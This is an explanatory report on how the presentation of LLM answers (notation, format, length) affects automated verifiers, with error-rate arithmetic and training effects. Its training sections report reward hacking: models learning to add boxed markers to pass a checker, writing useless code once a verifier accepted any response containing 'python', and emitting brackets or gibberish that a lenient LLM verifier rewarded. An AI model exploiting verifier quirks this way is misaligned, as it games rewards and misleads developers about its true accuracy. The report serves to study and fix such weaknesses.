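# How the presentation of a model's answer affects automated verification

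## What does a verifier do, and what counts as presentation?

A verifier is a program or model that reads a response to a problem and either accepts it as correct or rejects it. Language models produce far more answers than people can check, so developers leave much of the checking to verifiers. In practice, a verdict depends on the response's presentation as well as its correctness, although ideally only correctness would matter. Presentation means the response's length, structure, notation and style, as distinct from what it claims.

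Developers use verifiers at three points. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each problem, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. On a benchmark, the share of responses that the verifier accepts becomes the model's reported accuracy. A system can also make many attempts at one problem and submit one that the verifier accepts. Xin (2026) points out in *Where the Verifier Fails* that the verifiers that supply training rewards also produce the scores on mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K. A quirk in one verifier can therefore affect both what a model learns and its reported accuracy.

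### Kinds of verifier

A rule-based answer matcher checks only the final answer. It finds the answer in the response, often inside a "boxed" marker that the prompt asks the model to use, then rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, which is a known correct answer. It may compare the two as strings, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. Matchers are consistent and need little compute, but they recognize only the equivalences that their programmers wrote down. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a matcher may treat as different answers.

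A language model can make the same comparison more flexibly. It receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and judges whether the two answers agree. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes models fine-tuned for this task from general models prompted to do it. Some systems combine methods. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran a matcher first and used a model only when the matcher rejected a response.

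Designers choose how much of the response a verifier model sees. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) write the verdict as V(H(Q, R), A), where Q is the question, R the response and A the reference answer. The function H either extracts the boxed answer or passes on the whole response. In their collection of about 4,000 science and mathematics questions, responses averaged 4,553 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A verifier given the whole response therefore sees much more presentation than one given only the extracted answer.

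An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to act as a verifier. It can work without a reference answer, in which case it has to determine for itself whether the response is correct. This is normal when a system chooses among attempts at a new problem, because nobody has the answer yet. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in this role. Each model wrote out its reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before giving its verdict.

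Process verifiers check the steps of a solution as well as its final answer, and their designers disagree on what makes a solution correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-level checking, marks a whole response wrong if any step is wrong. *OPV* (2025) is more lenient and instructs its verifier to accept a step that contains an accurate revision, and to accept a solution that tries several approaches if one of them is sound. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to separate fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. The same untidy solution could therefore pass under one standard and fail under another.

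Proof assistants are the strictest verifiers. In Lean, the best known, a person or a model writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every inference. Persuasive prose has no effect on the kernel. But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement captures the intended problem. Lean can also protect the other kinds of verifier from bad reference answers. For example, the procedure in *RePro* (2026) keeps a rewritten benchmark problem only if Lean verifies a proof of its answer.

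### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a wrong response, which is a false acceptance, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Precision and recall are also common in the literature. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so it equals one minus the false rejection rate.

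Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, 400 of them correct, and the verifier has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong responses | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90% and precision is 360 out of 390, or about 92%. The measured accuracy is 39%, close to the true 40% even though 70 verdicts are wrong, because the 40 correct responses that the verifier rejected nearly balance the 30 wrong ones that it accepted.

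This balance is an accident of the numbers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, which in plain terms is:

measured accuracy = (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate) × true accuracy + false acceptance rate

With the rates above, the errors cancel only when the true accuracy is one third. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 73%, and one that is right 10% of the time would score 13.5%. Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy.

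Presentation complicates the correction because it can cause the same verifier to have different error rates on two models. A second model might also be right 40% of the time but write its answers in a notation that doubles the false rejection rate to 20%. It would score 35%, four points below the first model. Correcting its score with the first model's error rates would still give about 35% rather than 40%.

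When a system chooses among many attempts, the verifier's precision limits how often it can submit a correct answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that a system submits a correct answer if it picks at random among the accepted attempts. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, independently on each attempt, ten attempts checked by the verifier from the table give a 91.6% chance of success, compared with 99.4% for a perfect verifier. With the table's verifier, more attempts cannot raise the chance above 92.3%, which is its precision on that problem.

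In training, the pattern of a verifier's errors matters as well as their number. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format. Errors due to presentation are systematic, and a model can learn to provoke or avoid them. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, models learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

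Rule-based verifiers tend to reject correct answers, while LLM judges tend to accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that three rule-based matchers had a precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which a rule-based checker made no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections, while a language model made 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections.

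The lean toward acceptance is not universal, and it differs between models. When Kong and colleagues asked models to judge 888 proofs written by other models, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs and rejected under 4% of the valid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. A single accuracy figure would hide most of this difference.

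The original papers differ in which outcome they call "positive". For Kong and colleagues, as for Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, instead calls an invalid proof that passes a "false negative". That convention is natural when the verifier's task is to find flaws. *Adjudicator* (2025), on finding mislabelled data, likewise defines its positive class as "label is an error". From here on, this report avoids the confusion by using "false acceptance" and "false rejection", terms that also appear in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026).

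### One solution in three presentations

Consider the problem of finding the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶. A model might write a rambling chain of thought:

> Powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3, then 1, and then 7 again, because the last digit of one power decides the last digit of the next. So it repeats every four. 2026 is 4 times 506 plus 2. Remainder 2, so that's 3? No, remainder 1 is 7, so remainder 2 is the next one along. It ends in 9, not 3.

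It might give the same argument in numbered steps:

> 1. The first four powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1.
> 2. The last digit of one power determines the last digit of the next, and the fifth power ends in 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four powers.
> 3. 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2.
> 4. So 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same digit as 7². Answer: 9.

Or it might state a lemma, an intermediate result with its own proof, and then apply it:

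> Lemma. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1.
> Proof. The first four powers end in these digits. The last digit of one power determines the last digit of the next, and 7 × 1 = 7 restarts the cycle.
> Solution. Since 2026 = 4 × 506 + 2, the number 7²⁰²⁶ ends in the same digit as 7², which is 9.

All three reach 9 by the same reasoning, so they differ almost entirely in presentation. Changing the answer to 3 or deleting the reason why the digits repeat would change the content. Li and colleagues drew a similar line when they labelled their data. Their annotators treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer and ignored differences in spelling and punctuation, but they marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then stated a different one.

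The line between presentation and content is less clear in some cases. The rambling version briefly suggests 3 and then withdraws it, while the tidy versions leave out this slip. Leaving it out doesn't change the final claim, but it gives a process verifier, which examines every step, one fewer thing to flag.

Unstated assumptions are a harder case. Sun describes a valid proof about a certain kind of group that experts take to be "linear" by convention. Sun's verifier did not apply the convention and did not accept the proof. Stating the assumption would give the verifier a premise it lacked, even though experts already know it.

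### How presentation changes a verdict

The most mechanical way presentation can affect the verdict is by preventing the verifier from finding or parsing the answer. A matcher that looks for a boxed answer finds none in the rambling solution above. A matcher that takes the last number in the text extracts 3 and rejects a correct response. Xin found a configuration of a common matching library that accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it.

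The problem also occurs outside mathematical notation. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of a verifier for scientific computing tasks. The verifier accepted three of 800 invalid outputs and rejected six of 400 valid variations of correct outputs. All six rejected variations described the right surface with a different mesh, the network of small flat pieces that represents a shape in a computer.

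Presentation can also make the check itself harder or easier. With the numbered solution, a process verifier can test one line at a time. With the rambling one it must first work out which claims still stand. Legibility is the name for this property: how easily a given verifier can follow a piece of reasoning and judge it correctly. (Checkability is a stricter, formal relative, which requires a verifier that accepts all of a prover's correct solutions and that no incorrect solution can fool.)

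A verifier also has to deal with omissions and unusual notation. In the study by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and the researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors.

Finally, an answer's style can influence a verifier's judgment. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Four of the judges strongly preferred the Markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Because the judges compared two answers rather than accepting or rejecting one, the result shows a preference for a format but does not give a false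 acceptance rate.

Persuasion and legibility can look alike if one counts only acceptances. Making a response easier to check should reduce both false rejections and false acceptances. A persuasive style makes the verifier more willing to accept any response, so false rejections fall but false acceptances rise. Any test of presentation therefore needs wrong responses as well as correct ones. Some measures include both, such as balanced verifiability, which gives equal weight to four kinds of case.

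A fair test must also hold correctness fixed while varying the presentation. Comparing the long and short responses that models happen to produce doesn't isolate the effect of length, because length may be correlated with other factors that affect the verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognise correct responses less often on hard problems, and miss errors more often when strong models make them. If hard problems also lead to longer responses, length will seem to make verifiers less accurate when the cause is partly difficulty.

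Xin's method avoids this. It starts from a known correct answer and applies only rewrites that preserve its mathematical meaning, so every rejection is false and no human needs to check it. The method isolates the effect of notation but does not measure how often the effect occurs in practice. Because the rewrites are not equally common in real responses, Xin does not estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score.

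## Can the way a final answer is written make a verifier get it wrong?

Yes, and the resulting error is usually that the verifier rejects a correct answer. Notation can cause an error when a matcher extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form or compares it with the reference answer.

### Finding the answer

Models usually mark a final answer with `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. An extraction program typically takes the contents of the last box, so it may find nothing if the model omits the box, and it picks up only the second root if the model boxes the two roots of an equation separately. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project, which trains open models, that changing only the extraction method can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

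Extraction and comparison may be separate programs, and developers can mismatch them. Xin audited two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used Hugging Face library, and a DeepSeek-Math program that cleans up strings before comparing them. When correct answers were still inside their boxes, Math-Verify's default LaTeX configuration accepted 75% of them, its plain-expression configuration accepted 8%, and the string program accepted none. Xin does not count these rejections as bugs because the string program, for instance, was never described as able to extract answers. But a developer who connects it to raw responses will get false rejections. When "The answer is" came before a correct answer, the three programs accepted between 28% and 49% of such answers.

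### Putting the answer in a standard form

Normalisation removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces. Hugging Face had reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each answer with itself, and blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and measured how many harmless rewrites each evaluation program accepted, excluding forms that the program did not claim to handle. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures for Math-Verify's default configuration, which suggests a simpler problem than parsing LaTeX.

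The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the harmless rewrites. A benchmark score "from Math-Verify" therefore means little unless the researchers also report the configuration, which Xin notes they almost never do.

Malformed LaTeX is a harder problem. A person can read a fraction with a missing brace, but a parser may stop with an error. If the training system records that error as a reward of 0, it penalises a correct answer. Parsers can also fail on valid notation. Xin's fourth program, which tries string, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn, returned no verdict on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites and was correct on the rest.

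The programmer has to decide whether the normaliser should strip units. If it does, it will match "180 minutes" with a reference answer of "180", but it will also match "180 hours".

### Deciding whether two answers match

Some equivalent answers look very different. In the examples below, the fraction comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the angle from Huang and colleagues, and the range from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The equation and the chemical name come from Li and colleagues.

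| Reference answer | Response | What the verifier has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12/36 | The fraction reduces to 1/3 |
| y = (2/3)x − 20/3 | x = (3/2)y + 10 | Both equations describe the same line |
| π/4 | 45° | The question asks for an angle, and the units differ |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | An interval and an inequality can give the same range |
| NaCl | sodium chloride | The formula and the name refer to one compound |

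A computer algebra program can handle the first two rows if someone tells it to solve both equations for the same variable. The angle is harder because the verifier may need the question as well as the two answers. Comparing the answers in the last row requires knowledge of chemistry rather than algebra.

Whether a verifier should accept a rounded answer is a judgment that depends on how much precision the question asks for. Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 when the reference answer is 600/7, and 1.3% when it is 1.27%. Their count of false rejections therefore depends partly on their own standard for rounding.

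Numerical tolerance can also cause false acceptances. Xin's fourth program allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which puts 10,001 within tolerance of a reference answer of 10,000. The program rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or higher.

### How often verifiers get it wrong

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues reported for rule-based matchers is for the simplest of the three, which mainly compares strings. The other two, which parse LaTeX, averaged 92% and 93%. On a broader dataset that included physics and finance, all three recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the complex problems that only those models can solve.

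Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 responses that a matcher called Prime Verifier had rejected, and asked two language models to check them again. Both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers read 200 of the responses judged correct and agreed with all but one judgment. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, although the abstract describes it as if it covered all responses. The team generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, so if most of the other responses were correct and accepted, the false rejection rate was nearer 10%. That would be close to the 10.4% mentioned earlier, which Cai and colleagues reported for a rule-based checker on MATH problems.

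The share of a verifier's rejections that are mistaken also depends on how often the model is right. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) estimates that its strict symbolic matcher wrongly rejected a response, or compared it with a faulty reference answer, in 8.7% of all cases. These cases made up only 10.5% of rejections, because the matcher rejected about five in six responses and most of those responses were incorrect. It made no false acceptances in a sample of 400.

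An eight-billion-parameter LLM judge disagreed with that matcher 59 times on the same sample. The paper treats this count as an upper limit on the judge's errors. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.5, about 68% of the responses that GPT-5.5 accepted and the matcher rejected were correct or had a faulty reference.

The LLM verifier that Cai and colleagues tested accepted many wrong answers, but some language models err less often. Huang and colleagues found that general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to compare answers with a reference, averaged about 99% precision and 97% recall on ordinary responses across four mathematics datasets.

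### Extracted answers and full responses

A verifier that sees the full response can find an answer that isn't boxed, or a definition that the box leaves out. Li and colleagues used VerifyBench to test how much seeing the full response helps. One model, QwQ-32B, answered the benchmark's 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and human annotators labelled 45% of its responses correct. Each verifier saw either the boxed answer or the full response, and could write at most either 8 or about 4,000 tokens.

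Li and colleagues report recall and accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that agree with the human labels. With short output, the specialised verifier xVerify-9B-C was 89.07% accurate on extracted answers and 90.96% accurate on full responses. Its accuracy rose by two points in physics and barely changed in chemistry.

The general models were more sensitive to the setting. When they were given only the extracted answer and a short output limit, they often resorted to literal string matching and did poorly. They did substantially better with more context and longer output. Models that write out their reasoning first, such as the Qwen3 series, couldn't work at all with short output because they used up the 8 tokens before reaching a verdict. With the full response and long output, Qwen3-14B reached 91.11%, slightly above xVerify-9B-C's 90.86%.

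However, even a verifier with specialised training can reach different verdicts depending on whether it sees the full response or only the extracted answer. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which also reasons before giving its verdict, recognised 94% of the correct responses when given the extracted answers but only 86% when given the full responses.

Accuracy can hide large changes in the kind of error a verifier makes. On full responses to mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 78% accurate with either output limit, but its recall was 92% with short output and 48% with long output. Its accuracy could only have held steady if it also accepted far fewer wrong responses with long output. xVerify-8B-I was 82% accurate in mathematics but accepted only 56% of the correct responses, which is possible only because most of the mathematics responses were wrong. If used as a training reward,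 it would have penalised nearly half of the model's correct responses.

The design does not isolate the effect of presentation, because a full response also gives the verifier more information than a boxed answer does. One model wrote all the responses, so the results may differ for models that use different notation.

### What these errors do in training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, scores a model's responses to the same problem against each other. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight correct responses, four in a notation that the matcher accepts and four in one that it rejects. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first four responses score +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the first notation more likely, although both are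 equally correct. If the matcher rejects all eight, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

This loss of signal is common. Early in training runs by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the problems. When language models rechecked the responses, the figure was 35%. On average, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the responses at each training step.

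Gupta and Joshi note a case in which models learned to add `\boxed{}` to pass Math-Verify. A rising reward can therefore mean that a model has learned the expected format without getting better at mathematics. Some training systems also penalize bad formatting. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that when false rejections have erased the signal about correctness, this penalty can leave a signal about formatting instead.

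If a verifier's errors are random, theory predicts that they multiply the learning signal by 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate, the same factor that links measured accuracy to true accuracy. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues conclude that learning slows while this factor is positive and reverses when it is negative. At the rates Cai and colleagues measured on MATH problems, the factor is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier.

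Experiments with random verifier errors give mixed results. In single code-training runs with a 5% false acceptance rate, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found almost the same peak reward at a 50% false rejection rate (0.896) as at a 5% rate (0.892). By contrast, *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that random errors still harmed two small models on GSM8K even when the models wrote many more responses per problem.

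Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors that depend on format in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX marker for a displayed equation. The models first stopped using the marker and then learned the arithmetic. They became about as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier, but took longer to get there.

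The natural errors that Xu and colleagues studied did more harm. Repairing them raised one model's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and another's from 57.2% to 60.0%. A likely reason is that no single change of notation avoids them all. Egashira and colleagues' models only had to drop one marker, whereas Prime Verifier might require an interval for one problem and an English phrase for the next.

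False acceptances did more damage in the arithmetic experiments. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, the false acceptance rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response earned the same reward, and learning stalled below the level reached with a perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the models began to write useless code instead of doing arithmetic, and one model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

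Developers may not notice from the training data that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these errors. They propose checking some responses independently and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced false acceptances and increased correctness.

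### Strict formats or tolerant verifiers?

One remedy is to tell the model to write its answer in a form that the matcher can parse. This is easy to do, adds no false acceptances, and works well for missing boxes. It helps much less when the matcher fails to recognize that two answers are equivalent. Xu and colleagues included only responses with a boxed answer, and the matcher still falsely rejected roughly 87,000 of them. A prompt can also specify units, rounding and interval notation, but the score then depends more on how well the model follows instructions.

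Developers can also avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers, such as plain numbers. Xu and colleagues trained a model this way on questions from the DeepScaleR dataset, and it scored 53.0% on a benchmark of answers that are hard to verify. A model trained with the same matcher on questions that had triggered false rejections scored 58.6%. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, so answer format may not explain the whole gap, but the result suggests that excluding questions with awkward answers hurts the model's performance.

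The alternative is a more tolerant verifier, often a language model that reviews only the matcher's rejections. TinyV, a verifier trained by Xu and colleagues, raised the score on the hard-to-verify benchmark from 58.6% to 68.7% and added about 6% to training costs. Huang and colleagues used a small general model in the same role, which raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. In a result cited by Gupta and Joshi, xVerify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points, although it was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers.

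This arrangement can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't reduce false acceptances and may add some. Huang and colleagues ran into false acceptances when they fine-tuned their small model to be a better verifier. It became more accurate on a fixed test set, but after about 450 training iterations, the model being trained with it was getting rewarded for outputting a single bracket or gibberish. A version of xVerify that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning held up much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those from GPT-4o, which served as the check.

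Cai and colleagues keep the matcher but correct the training update. Their method sends about 10% of the matcher's rejections to a small language model to estimate the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report that it scored 31.2 in a test where false rejections depended on the answer's format, compared with 20.4 without correction. The method has not been tested against errors that a model can exploit to get wrong answers accepted.

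Strict formats and tolerant verifiers work best together. A developer can ask the model to box its final answer and can remove stray punctuation with almost no effort, which leaves fewer rejections for a second verifier to review. The evidence supports using a second verifier that gives its verdict directly, and independently checking a sample of the answers it accepts.

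## Do longer responses make verification less accurate, and does summarising help?

A process verifier has to read a whole solution, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. LLM judges find errors less reliably in longer responses, but length may not be the cause, because longer responses are also more likely to be wrong and tend to come from harder problems. Summarising a response before checking it is a plausible remedy, though the best evidence for it doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effect of training the verifier.

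### Longer responses are more often wrong

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH from two small reasoning models. The table gives the average response length in tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |
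| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |

The researchers capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, which may account for some of the gap on MATH, because responses cut off at the cap are both long and wrong. However, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on six mathematics benchmarks with a cap of about 32,000 tokens, even among responses that finished before the cap.

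Question difficulty probably explains much of the pattern. In the data from Su and colleagues, a model's responses were shortest on average for questions it answered correctly all ten times, and longest for questions it never answered correctly. But length also predicted correctness among responses to the same question. In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with length at first and then fell. In the fourth, the shortest responses were the most accurate. They suspect that a model may introduce new mistakes if it keeps reasoning after finding the right answer. Another possible explanation is that a model writes more when it can't work out the answer.

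The link extends beyond mathematics. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways of detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, in two models' answers to factual questions. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. The average length of several sampled answers scored 0.72 for one model and 0.71 for the other. Semantic entropy, a more elaborate measure of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.77 and 0.73.

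A verifier that just rejected long answers would therefore look fairly competent. It would also reject every correct answer that happened to be long.

### Why the correlation proves little

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of correct ones, whatever their length. If 90% of short responses are correct, the verifier misjudges 6.5% of them. If only 40% of long responses are correct, it misjudges 14%. The error rate more than doubles even though length has no effect on the verifier.

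Researchers can remove this effect by reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, but hard problems can still confound the comparison.

DeltaBench, a benchmark for finding errors in long chains of thought, shows how hard such data are to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 1,236 chains from early reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens. Human annotators marked the faulty sections, and LLM judges then tried to find them all. The judges' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, scored only 40.8% overall, though newer models would probably do better.

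The performance of process reward models, which score each step or section, varied less with response length. He et al. attribute this to the models working through the sections in order. The best of these models still scored only 29.2% overall.

DeltaBench shows that judges do worse on long reasoning. However, its long chains answered different questions from the short ones and contained more sections to search, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of difficulty and content.

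### Experiments that change length alone

A cleaner test adds text that carries no new information and checks whether the verdict changes. *The Illusion of Progress* includes such a test for ROUGE-L, a measure of the words that a response shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A common rule labels a response a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labelled a hallucination. Writing the sentence twice lowers the score to 0.15.

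Length therefore directly causes false rejections under this rule. In the paper's data, responses of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true. Repeating the sentences in a response also made hallucination detection look better when the labels came from ROUGE. On one dataset the detection score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the repetition added no new information.

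LLM judges don't divide by the word count, so this result doesn't apply to them. The closest experiments on language models involve tasks other than verification, and their results conflict.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question.

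Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that for retrieval the problem is usually competing content. A language model divides its attention among the tokens it has read, and the shares add up to one. The share that goes to the evidence is:

evidence's share = evidence's weight ÷ (evidence's weight + total weight of everything else)

If the evidence has a weight of 100 and each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens has a weight of 0.01, the evidence gets 91% of the attention. Adding one rival statement with a weight of 100 cuts the evidence's share to 48%.

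Liu tested this by hiding a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asking five small models for the code. With neutral filler, one of the models was at least 96% accurate even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the fact, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The contradictions caused most of the drop. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate without a contradiction and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one.

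Liu also questions a method used in the earlier study, which hid the filler from the model's attention but still counted its positions. In Liu's retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler this way lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Hiding the filler may have lowered accuracy by creating long gaps in position that did not occur in the model's training.

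This doesn't settle whether length alone hurts reasoning, and Liu accepts that it still may. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 4,096 tokens of blank space reduced one model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text reduced it only to 57.5%.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studied models handling many items in one prompt. With the number of items fixed, padding each item with sentences such as "The grass is green" more than doubled the prompt's length but left success rates broadly similar.

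If these results also hold for verification, a few hundred extra words of explanation should reduce accuracy less than a few abandoned calculations. A chain of thought that first gives x = 3 and later corrects it to x = 9 contains two conflicting values for x, much like the two codes for the river. However, none of these experiments tested a verifier, and checking an argument takes more than retrieving a fact.

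### Why long reasoning can be harder to check

A step in a long solution may depend on something much earlier, such as a definition on the first page. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a step verifier as one that decides whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming those earlier steps are correct. It accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. To check step 40, the verifier may have to work out which of the previous 39 steps that step relies on.

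A mistake in those earlier steps makes this harder, because the verifier may treat a false statement as a premise. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks each step using only premises that have already passed verification. On very long synthetic chains, the method reached an F1 score of 90.3%, a gain of 27.6 points. The size of the gain suggests that unreliable premises cause many of the errors on long chains.

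Verifiers can also mistake an abandoned attempt for an error in the final argument. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to training data. A common labelling method marks everything after the first mistake as wrong. In the rambling solution for the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶, the first mistake is suggesting that the answer is 3, so this method would also mark the correction to 9 as wrong. Yang and colleagues instead labelled where an error carries forward and where the model recovers from it, and trained a process reward model on 1.7 million such examples.

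Long chains contain a lot of material that a verifier doesn't need. In DeltaBench, 27% of sections were redundant, and about 68% of the passages where a model reconsidered its work were useless. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections after a model's first candidate answer rarely change that answer.

Length can also make a verifier too lenient. If it gives longer steps higher scores, it can accept a wrong step because of its length. *CoLD* (2025) addresses this bias in process reward models by estimating how much of a step's score comes from its length and subtracting that amount.

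### How false alarms add up

A verifier that rarely makes mistakes on individual steps can still reject many correct long solutions. Suppose it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, and rejects any solution with a flagged step. A correct solution with n steps then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose also that each wrong solution has one faulty step, which the verifier catches 70% of the time.

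| Steps | Chance that a correct solution passes | Chance that a wrong solution passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The false rejection rate rises from about 10% to 39%, while the false acceptance rate falls. Extra steps make this verifier stricter, but it rejects some wrong solutions only because it flagged a correct step. To keep the false rejection rate at 10% for 50 steps, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of correct steps.

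*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar effect. The researchers reversed half of the statements in short logical arguments and asked four small models to label each statement true or false. As the arguments grew to as many as 13 steps, the share of statements labelled correctly barely changed, but the chance of getting every label right fell.

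The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes often cluster. A verifier that mishandles a convention may flag every step that uses it and make no mistakes elsewhere. In the extreme case, it would flag every step in 1% of correct solutions and none in the rest. The average rate would still be 1% per step, but 99% of correct solutions would pass, however long they were. The true pass rate for correct 50-step solutions could therefore be well above 0.61.

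Clustering also limits the benefit of running the verifier several times and taking a majority vote. Voting removes random false alarms, but a verifier that misinterprets a convention will probably raise the same false alarm each time.

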